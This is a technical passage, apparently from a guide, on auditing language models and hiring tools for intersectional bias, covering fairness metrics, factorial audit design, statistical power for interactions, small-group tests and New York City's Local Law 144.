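Several fairness metrics have "intersectional" in their description, but a high score on one of them need not mean that two attributes interact. Kanubala and Valera divide discrimination involving two attributes into four classes, based on the average effect of each attribute and the difference-of-differences formula for their interaction:

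| Class | Separate effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | One attribute | None |
| Multiple | Both attributes | None |
| Intersectional | None | Yes |
| Compounded | Both attributes | Yes |

Multiple discrimination is the accumulation of the two attributes' average effects. Intersectional discrimination, in this narrow sense, requires an interaction when neither attribute has an average effect. Compounded discrimination combines accumulation with an interaction, and Kanubala and Valera also use the term when there is an interaction but only one attribute has an average effect.

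Kanubala and Valera simulated 10,000 loan decisions for each class, plus a set with no discrimination, and calculated four metrics. These included the subgroup measure by Kearns and colleagues, which weights each group's gap by the group's size, and demographic disparity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest approval rate to the highest. All four metrics were higher for multiple discrimination than for intersectional discrimination, and highest for compounded discrimination. Every metric also rose when they strengthened either the separate effects or the interaction.

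The formulas explain why a score can't reveal the source of a gap. Consider two invented lenders:

| Approval rate | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction | Demographic disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 80% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lender B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | −20 points | 0.25 |

At lender A, being a woman and being Black each lower the approval rate by 10 points. At lender B, only Black women are worse off, by 20 points. The demographic disparity is the same at both lenders because it uses only the highest and lowest rates.

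The finding that metrics respond more strongly to additive effects is less secure. In the simulation of intersectional discrimination, the extra term applies only to Black women. Since half of the women are Black, the term also makes average approval rates differ between women and men, and likewise between Black and white people. Under Kanubala and Valera's own definitions, these separate average effects put the dataset in the compounded class. A dataset that met their definition of intersectional discrimination would look more like the classifier that approves only Black men and white women.

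The simulation also sets the strength of each term in a formula but doesn't control the resulting gaps in approval rates, so a metric could score multiple discrimination higher just because that dataset had larger gaps. Because Kanubala and Valera rescaled each metric so that its lowest score across the datasets became 0, the near-zero scores for the dataset without discrimination don't prove that the metrics are well calibrated.

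Despite these problems, they are right that a metric based on gaps between groups measures the total disparity, whatever its source. This is useful for someone who wants to know how badly the worst-off group fares. The auditor must still decide how to combine the gaps into one score, and Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond base metric* that different choices can lead to conflicting verdicts.

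### Mostly addition, or one trait in charge?

ADDIS flagged only 3% of combinations as non-additive. But in the survey simulations by Rennard and Xypolopoulos, a single trait explained a model's errors better than the sum of two traits in more than three-quarters of comparisons. The choice of models can't fully explain this difference, because both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, which was one of the most one-sided models in the survey simulations.

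Rahul and colleagues had models rate a described individual, whereas Rennard and Xypolopoulos had them predict a group's survey answers. The difference between individuals and groups is probably not the main reason the two studies' results differed, because Rennard and Xypolopoulos got much the same result when models played one respondent at a time.

The single-trait baselines matter more. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured each trait's effect in a prompt that mentioned no other trait, then checked whether the effects kept their full size when two traits were paired. The effects shrank in the models, where the two traits' weights added up to about 1, the equivalent of one trait's full effect. In real respondents, the weights added up to 1.83.

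Every persona in Rahul and colleagues' study had six attributes, so they never measured the effect of one attribute alone. Their regression estimates the effect of being poor among people who also have a stated gender, age, caste, religion and sexual orientation. If those five attributes weaken the effect of poverty, the coefficient for poverty is smaller, and ADDIS shows no interaction.

ADDIS can find an additive pattern even when one attribute completely dominates. If a model always uses gender and ignores class, the regression gives class a coefficient of about zero and fits the answers perfectly. If the model instead uses only gender for a random half of the personas and only class for the rest, each attribute has half of its full effect on average, and these average effects still add. ADDIS can detect dominance only when the dominant attribute varies with the attributes' values, for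 example if a model ignores class for transgender people but not for women.

Limited statistical power widens the difference between the two methods' results. The survey comparison always picks either the sum or a single trait, whereas ADDIS treats a cell as additive unless there is strong evidence against it. For example, a model might ignore the weaker of two attributes only when both apply. If each attribute has two equally common values and the weaker one normally shifts a rating by 0.4 standard deviations, the cell where both apply lies 0.1 standard deviations from its additive prediction. ADDIS found only 2% of planted interactions twice that size. The other 97% of combinations therefore include some that are additive and some for which the test was inconclusive.

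The two results are compatible if each fact has much less influence when it appears with others, but these reduced effects still mostly add up. Nobody has tested this directly by showing the same models both single facts and full profiles and measuring the same outcome in each case.

Testing a fact on a bare profile can overstate how many percentage points it shifts a gender guess in a fuller profile. The overstatement would be larger if models also give each fact less weight when others are present. The French records always contained several facts, so a regression on them would measure the effect of retirement only alongside other facts. The effects could appear almost perfectly additive in that regression, even if each is much weaker than it would be alone.

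## Designing an audit of combinations

Suppose an auditor wants to know how living situation, employment and education together shift a model's guess about gender. The French records use two categories for living situation and five for employment. They have none for education, so the auditor must choose them, for example no diploma, a vocational certificate, a secondary diploma and a degree. That makes 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 profiles, few enough to test every one.

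### Writing the records

Each profile needs background, because few real notes contain only three facts. If the auditor writes every profile with each of 10 occupations in each of 20 wordings, each profile has 200 versions and the audit has 8,000 records. The occupation is the person's current or most recent job, so that retired and unemployed people can have one too. Some of the ten should be jobs for which the model's prediction is uncertain, so that the other facts can change it.

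Wordings should differ in style but not in content. Rahul and colleagues didn't pair a scene with questionnaires about a trait if a detail in the scene could hint at that trait. In French, grammar can also hint at gender. Even "Seul", the hospital study's label for living alone, is masculine. Nouns can avoid this, such as "retraite" (retirement) instead of "retraité" (a retired man), and "foyer d'une personne" (one-person household) instead of "seul".

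The auditor should also randomise anything that could push the guess in one direction, such as the order of the facts and the direction of the answer scale. Rahul and colleagues always gave gender first and shuffled the other five attributes. In the French study, 1 always meant female and 7 always meant male, so a model that tended to choose high numbers would have seemed to favour men. Reversing the scale in half of the records would expose this tendency. For each pairing of an occupation with a wording, the auditor draws an order and a scale direction at random and keeps them for all 40 profiles, so that only the three facts change within a pairing.

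Twelve more profiles would fill a gap in existing research by showing whether a fact has less influence when it appears alongside others. One leaves out all three facts, and the other 11 each state a single fact, such as "retired", for comparison with the full profiles. This brings the total to 10,400 records, far fewer than the millions of requests that Tonneau and colleagues sent.

### Asking the question and recording "uncertain"

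The auditor gives the model each record in a new conversation, and the model answers on the seven-point scale from the French study. The auditor stores the raw answer, then sorts it into "man", "woman" or "uncertain" as that study did. Refusals need a separate code because declining to answer is different from being uncertain about the patient.

It is tempting to drop the "uncertain" answers and calculate the share of "man" among the rest. These invented results for 100 records per row show why that can mislead:

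| | "Man" | "Woman" | "Uncertain" | "Man" as a share of guesses | "Man" minus "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired, lives with others | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | +40 |
| Retired, lives alone | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100% | +10 |

Living alone makes the model answer "uncertain" more often. If an audit leaves those answers out, the model appears to lean further towards men. An audit should therefore publish the shares of "man", "woman" and "uncertain" answers for every profile.

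Before the full run, auditors should use a small pilot to check that the model's answers vary at all. Rahul and colleagues analysed a model only if its answers changed with the persona. This audit can't measure anything in a model that answers "uncertain" to everything, although the model may still use the same associations in other tasks. Some models provide the probability they assign to each possible answer, which is more informative than the answer itself. Ngo and colleagues chose not to use these probabilities so that their method would also work on closed models that don't provide them.

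### Fitting the regression

The main analysis is a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds that the model answers "man":

log-odds of "man" = constant + living situation + employment + education + the interactions between each two of them + occupation + wording

A factor with five values needs four coefficients, because four of the values are each compared with a baseline value. The three factors therefore need 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 coefficients for their separate effects and 4 + 3 + 12 = 19 for the interactions between pairs. The three-way interaction would add 12 and the constant one more, for a total of 40, the same as the number of profiles.

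The regression should include occupation even though every profile has the same mix of jobs, because leaving it out would pull the other facts' odds ratios toward 1, as in the earlier example where a true ratio of 2 appeared as 1.70. The auditor should then repeat the analysis with "woman" as the outcome, because a fact can change answers from "woman" to "uncertain" without adding any "man" answers.

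With 31 interaction coefficients and a 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance. The auditor can avoid this by naming the main question in advance. A natural choice is whether living alone has a different effect for retired people than for workers, since in European population data the effect reverses between younger and older people.

The 200 versions of a profile share 10 occupations and 20 wordings, so they are also not independent tests. If one odd wording makes the model guess "man", it does so in ten versions of every profile. One remedy is to draw 20 wordings at random with replacement, refit the regression on their records, and repeat this many times to see how much the estimates vary. Ten occupations are too few for resampling to work well, so it is better to show results for each occupation separately.

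### Why hospital records run short

An auditor could instead try to fill the 40 cells with real patients. The French study's 958 notes would average 24 per cell. If the model guessed "man" for about half of the patients in a cell of 24, the 95% margin of error would be plus or minus 20 percentage points.

The real numbers would be lower, because a note could enter the study without recording all three facts. If 80% of notes recorded living situation, 90% employment and 25% education, and these gaps were unrelated, only 172 notes would have all three, or about four per cell on average. Patients are also spread unevenly across cells, so retired people with little schooling would fill some, while there might be only one or two unemployed graduates who live alone.

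Including more facts makes the shortage much worse. Nine of the French determinants have fixed options: living situation (2), marital status (4), children (2), employment (5), tobacco, alcohol and drugs (3 each), housing (2) and physical activity (2). These allow 8,640 combinations, about nine for every note. The same determinants form only 36 pairs, with 296 cells in total. Each complete note falls into one cell of each pair, so the average cell would have 117 notes if no values were missing. Real records can therefore support an analysis of common pairs but not of full combinations.

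Running the model again on the same note doesn't solve this. In the French study, each model's three runs cover the same 958 patients. If repeat answers about one patient have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for overlapping clues makes three runs equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.07 independent answers. Running a model three times instead of once would then improve precision about as much as adding 68 patients.

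### Four times the sample, or sixteen

Interactions need much larger samples than separate effects. In a balanced design with two yes-or-no facts and N records, each of the four cells has N/4 records. If a single answer has variance σ², the average of n independent answers has variance σ²/n.

To measure the average effect of retirement, the auditor subtracts the average answer for the N/2 working people from the average for the N/2 retired people. The variances add:

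variance of the separate effect = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

The interaction is a difference of differences, so it combines four averages, each from only N/4 records:

variance of the interaction = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is 2σ/√N for the separate effect and twice that, 4σ/√N, for the interaction. Halving a standard error takes four times as many records, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Detecting an interaction as large as the separate effect therefore takes 4 times as many records as detecting the separate effect, and detecting an interaction half as large takes 16 times as many.

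For example, suppose retirement raises the share of "man" guesses by 10 points on average. If it adds 15 points for people who live alone and 5 for everyone else, the interaction is the difference between those two effects, which is also 10 points. If it adds 12.5 and 7.5 points instead, the interaction is 5 points.

The table shows how many independent records are needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the 5% level, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The counts apply to shares near 50%, where σ is 0.5.

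| Effect | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Separate effect of 10 points | 784 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 3,136 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 12,544 |

Even if all 958 French notes were complete and evenly divided, a regression on them could reliably detect a separate effect of 9 points, but only an interaction of 18 points or more. Finding no significant interaction would therefore be weak evidence that the effects of the facts add.

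An auditor needs far fewer records to detect a strong reversal. In the earlier invented example of work and living alone, about 140 records would be enough to detect the 48-point interaction, but no sample would be large enough to detect the average effect, because it is zero.

In the 40-profile design, comparing retired with working people in both living situations uses 16 of the profiles, or 3,200 of the 8,000 records. This is enough to detect an interaction of about 10 points. The audit may detect smaller interactions because the records are matched. If answers that share an occupation and a wording have a correlation of r, matching multiplies the variance by (1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of records needed for the same precision. Matching improves the estimates of separate effects just as much, so detecting an interaction still takes four times as many records as detecting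 a separate effect of the same size.

### Testing every profile or a fraction

A design that includes every combination is called a full factorial. Every record helps to estimate every effect, so the auditor can use the same 8,000 answers to estimate the effects of retirement, living alone and education, and all their interactions. But the number of profiles doubles with each yes-or-no fact that the auditor adds.

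A fractional factorial tests only a chosen part of the combinations. The price is that some effects become impossible to tell apart. Suppose a model ignores schooling, but retirement and living alone interact by 10 points. An auditor tests these four profiles instead of all eight:

| Profile | Probability of "man" |
|---|---|
| Retired, lives alone, left school early | 75% |
| Retired, lives with others, finished school | 50% |
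| Working, lives alone, finished school | 55% |
| Working, lives with others, left school early | 40% |

Leaving school early has no effect here, but it seems to add 5 points because the average is 57.5% for people who left early and 52.5% for those who finished. In these four profiles, the people who left early are either both retired and living alone or neither, while those who finished are only one of the two. Comparing the two levels of schooling therefore also measures the interaction between being retired and living alone. Statisticians call such effects aliased. Adding more wordings of the same four profiles cannot separate them.

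Larger fractions can separate the effects of single facts and pairs. With five yes-or-no facts, 16 of the 32 profiles are enough to estimate the average, the five single-fact effects and all ten interactions between pairs, as long as no three or more facts interact. With 13 facts there are 92 such quantities (1 + 13 + 78), and a standard design can separate them using 256 of the 8,192 profiles. That is many more than the 14 profiles of a one-at-a-time audit, but the larger design can measure the interaction between every pair of facts.

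Testing only a fraction of the combinations would remove few profiles from the 40-profile audit. Estimating the average, the separate effects and the pairwise interactions requires 28 profiles, so the auditor could drop at most 12 and could then no longer check for a three-way interaction. Fractions are worthwhile when an audit covers eight or ten facts. An auditor can also draw combinations at random, as Rahul and colleagues did. Random draws avoid complete aliasing, but they leave rare values with few personas.

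### Editing real records

A third option is to start from real notes and change two facts in each. The auditor makes four versions of a patient's record, one for each combination of working or retired and living alone or with others, and leaves everything else as the doctor wrote it. Rahul and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for caste and class, but with invented personas instead of real notes.

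Editing uses scarce records efficiently because every patient appears in all four cells. With 958 patients, the smallest interaction that the audit can reliably detect falls from 18 points to 9, or to 4 if the four answers about a patient have a correlation of 0.8. The other facts also keep their natural frequencies, so the results describe the model's behaviour on patients like those in the hospital.

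Some edits make a note contradictory or implausible. The retired factory manager in the French records, for example, lives with his wife and has a 57-year-old daughter. Changing "retired" to "working" would describe a man in his late seventies or older who still has a job, and saying that he lives alone would conflict with the mention of his wife. The neutral version of his note is easier to edit because it leaves out his daughter's age and the wording about his wife, but a married person who lives alone is still unusual. The auditor can restrict the test to notes whose four versions are all plausible, but then the results apply only to patients with such notes. Real records also have privacy limits, so the auditor would probably have to run the models inside the hospital.

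### Implausible people and real frequencies

Designs that combine attributes independently always produce some unrealistic personas. Rahul and colleagues say this approach "trades realism for estimability". Their personas included children with a stated sexual orientation, and they kept such cases so that they could produce estimates for every combination of attributes.

Assigning factors independently lets an auditor separate the effect of retirement from that of a former job. In real records the two go together, so the regression has to rely on the few patients for whom they don't. But independent assignment also produces implausible profiles, which a model may treat as mistakes or jokes, and the auditor could misread this as an interaction. The best protection is to define the categories so that few combinations are impossible. For example, if education means the highest level completed,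 a student training for a trade can have no diploma. The auditor can mark in advance any combinations that are still implausible, then report the results with and without them.

An audit with equal numbers in every cell also doesn't measure how many patients the model affects. If a combination shifts the share of "man" guesses by 20 points but describes only 1% of patients, it changes the guess for 2 patients in 1,000. A combination that shifts the share by 8 points but describes 15% of patients changes the guess for 12 in 1,000. An auditor can estimate the shifts from the balanced design and weight them by how common each combination is in the hospital. Both the unweighted and weighted shifts matter, because a small group may still be treated much worse than everyone else.

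### Small cells

In a designed audit, the auditor can fill a small cell by writing more records, but this is usually impossible in an audit of real patients or applicants. ADDIS skips cells with fewer than 50 members, while MAIHDA shrinks estimates for small cells towards the additive prediction. Merging categories, such as the two middle levels of education, makes cells larger but can hide differences within the merged group.

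Combining attributes can produce a very large number of groups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) give an example in which three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 groups. They argue that a single figure for a very small group is meaningless. For example, a model's accuracy for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%.

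Their solution is to set a minimum standard and calculate a range for each group:

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

Here m is the model's measured performance for the group and n is the number of people in it. An "optimist" rejects the model only if the whole range lies below the standard, while a "pessimist" accepts it only if the whole range lies above. For gender guesses, m could be the share of patients for whom the model guesses correctly or answers "uncertain". If this share is 60% in a group of 25 patients, the range is 44% to 76%. With a standard of 70%, the optimist would accept the model and the pessimist would reject it. In a group of 250, the range is 55% to 65%, and both would reject it.

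Himmelreich and colleagues object to measures that allow larger gaps for groups that make up less of the data, such as the one by Kearns and colleagues. A group can be a small part of a dataset and still include many people. Collecting more data on a group can also make the measured gap worse. In their example, a model performs at 15% for one group and 85% overall. If the group is 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the auditor recruits more members until the group is 20% of the data, the gap rises to 0.14 (misprinted in the paper as 0.014), although the model treats the group as before.

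The optimist's test has a similar weakness, since a model can pass when there is too little data to fail it. Himmelreich and colleagues found that scores on both tests tended to rise with more data on 18 standard datasets, but they used the extra data to train the models, which improved them. Their result offers little reassurance to someone auditing a finished language model, whose performance doesn't change as the auditor collects more records. For such audits, the pessimist's test gives the better incentive.

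The formula also fails when everyone in a cell has the same result. If a model is right about all three patients in a cell, m is 1 and the range runs from 100% to 100%, so even an auditor who judges by the low end of the range would accept the model on the evidence of three people.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, avoid this by changing the method for small groups. They compare a group with everyone else and count the favourable and unfavourable decisions on each side. If all four counts are at least 30, they use an ordinary significance test. Otherwise they use Bayesian estimation. They treat all possible rates as equally likely, update on the data, and draw many plausible values for the difference between the two rates. If the middle 95% of these values excludes zero, they conclude that the group's rate differs.

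Their method shows how extreme a small group's results must be before an auditor can draw any conclusion. The table shows the results of applying it to gender guesses.

| Share guessed "man" among all patients | "Man" guesses needed in a cell of 10 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 9 |

If the model guesses "man" for 90% of all patients, no cell with fewer than 35 patients can show a significantly higher rate, even if the model guesses "man" for every one. In the average French cell of 24 patients, with an overall share of 50%, the model would have to guess "man" for at least 17 for the difference to be significant. An auditor who tests 40 cells this way should expect about two false alarms. Dividing the 5% threshold by 40 prevents most of these but raises the requirement from 17 patients to 20.

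Ferrara and colleagues also compared their test with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 10 percentage points. They split American data on predicted reoffending at random 20 times. For one small group, the fixed rule found a violation in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in all 20. In census data, the fixed rule missed a gap in a large group that was below 10 points but too consistent to be chance. But in a designed audit with thousands of records, trivial differences can also be statistically significant, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a shift would matter.

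Like the intersectional fairness metrics in the previous section, both methods measure a cell's total disparity, not its interaction.

### New York City's joint categories

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is a rare law that requires an audit of combinations. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The city's rules require separate calculations for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the 14 groups formed by combining two sexes with seven racial and ethnic categories.

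The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. In the rules' invented example of 2,571 applicants, the lowest impact ratio is 0.98 when applicants are grouped by sex and 0.84 when they are grouped by race. When they are grouped by both, the lowest is 0.789, for Native American women, which is a larger gap than either factor shows alone.

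This ratio depends on only 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. Without them, the lowest joint ratio is 0.806, for Black men. The exclusion would move the worst result from just below to just above American regulators' 80% rule of thumb, though the law itself sets no minimum.

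The auditor must still justify the exclusion and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. The rule's weakness is that it uses a group's share of the data, while reliability depends on the number of people in the group, as Himmelreich and colleagues point out. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,999, even though its selection rate has a margin of error of only about 2 points. In the city's other example, which has 168 applicants, groups of four are 2.4% of the data and must stay in. One of these groups has three members above the median score, so it ties for the highest rate and helps set the standard for the other groups.

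The rules don't require margins of error or a test of interaction, but readers can calculate both from the published counts. In the larger example, the tool selects 42.0% of Black men, 45.7% of Black women, 52.2% of white men and 51.2% of white women. The rate for women is 3.7 points higher than for men among Black applicants and 1.0 point lower among white applicants, an interaction of 4.7 points. Even with 1,187 people in the four groups, the margin of error on the interaction is about 12 points either way, so these figures are no evidence of a real interaction.

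Employers can use test data when they don't have enough records of their own for a statistically significant audit. They must explain how they obtained the data, but the rules don't require it to resemble real applicants.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. In December 2025, after reviewing the first two years of enforcement, the state comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of them never reached the department.

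The department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Repeat violations of Local Law 144 can cost an employer up to $1,500 a day. By November 2026 the department had more money and staff and was enforcing its laws generally more aggressively, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). This makes action under Local Law 144 more likely but isn't evidence that any has taken place. The law covers how tools treat applicants, so it would not require anyone to audit a model's guesses about gender.

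### What to report

An audit should publish the number of records and the shares of "man", "woman" and "uncertain" for each of the 40 profiles, because readers may want different measures. It can then summarise the main comparisons. The invented summary below covers retirement and living alone, averaged over education, occupation and wording, with 800 answers in each of the four groups. The 95% intervals treat the answers as independent.

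| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| "Man" guesses, working and living with others | 50% |
| "Man" guesses, working and living alone | 58% |
| "Man" guesses, retired and living with others | 62% |
| "Man" guesses, retired and living alone | 66% |
| Separate effects, starting from the first group | Living alone +8 points, retirement +12 points |
| Total shift for retired people living alone | +16 points (11 to 21) |
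| Interaction in percentage points | −4 (−11 to +3) |
| Interaction in log-odds | −0.15 (−0.43 to +0.13) |

The audit measures the total shift well, and that shift is larger than either separate effect. The interaction is much less certain. It is probably smaller than about 11 points, but the audit doesn't show that the effects of the two facts simply add. This conclusion is the same on both scales here. An audit with real records should also report how many records lacked each fact and which cells the auditor merged or left out.

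These figures don't measure how accurate the guesses are. Invented people have no actual gender to check the guesses against, so the auditor needs population data for the same combinations, with the same mix of occupations if possible. With real patients, the auditor can use their recorded gender instead.

The comparison should cover the interaction as well as the separate effects. Men make up 29% of Europeans aged 65 and over who live alone without children, but the model in the table guesses "man" for 66% of retired people who live alone. The European figures use age as a stand-in for retirement, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. In those figures, the interaction between age and living alone is about −1.5 in log-odds, ten times the model's −0.15. The model has learned to associate retirement with men, but it misses nearly all of the reversal among people who live alone.
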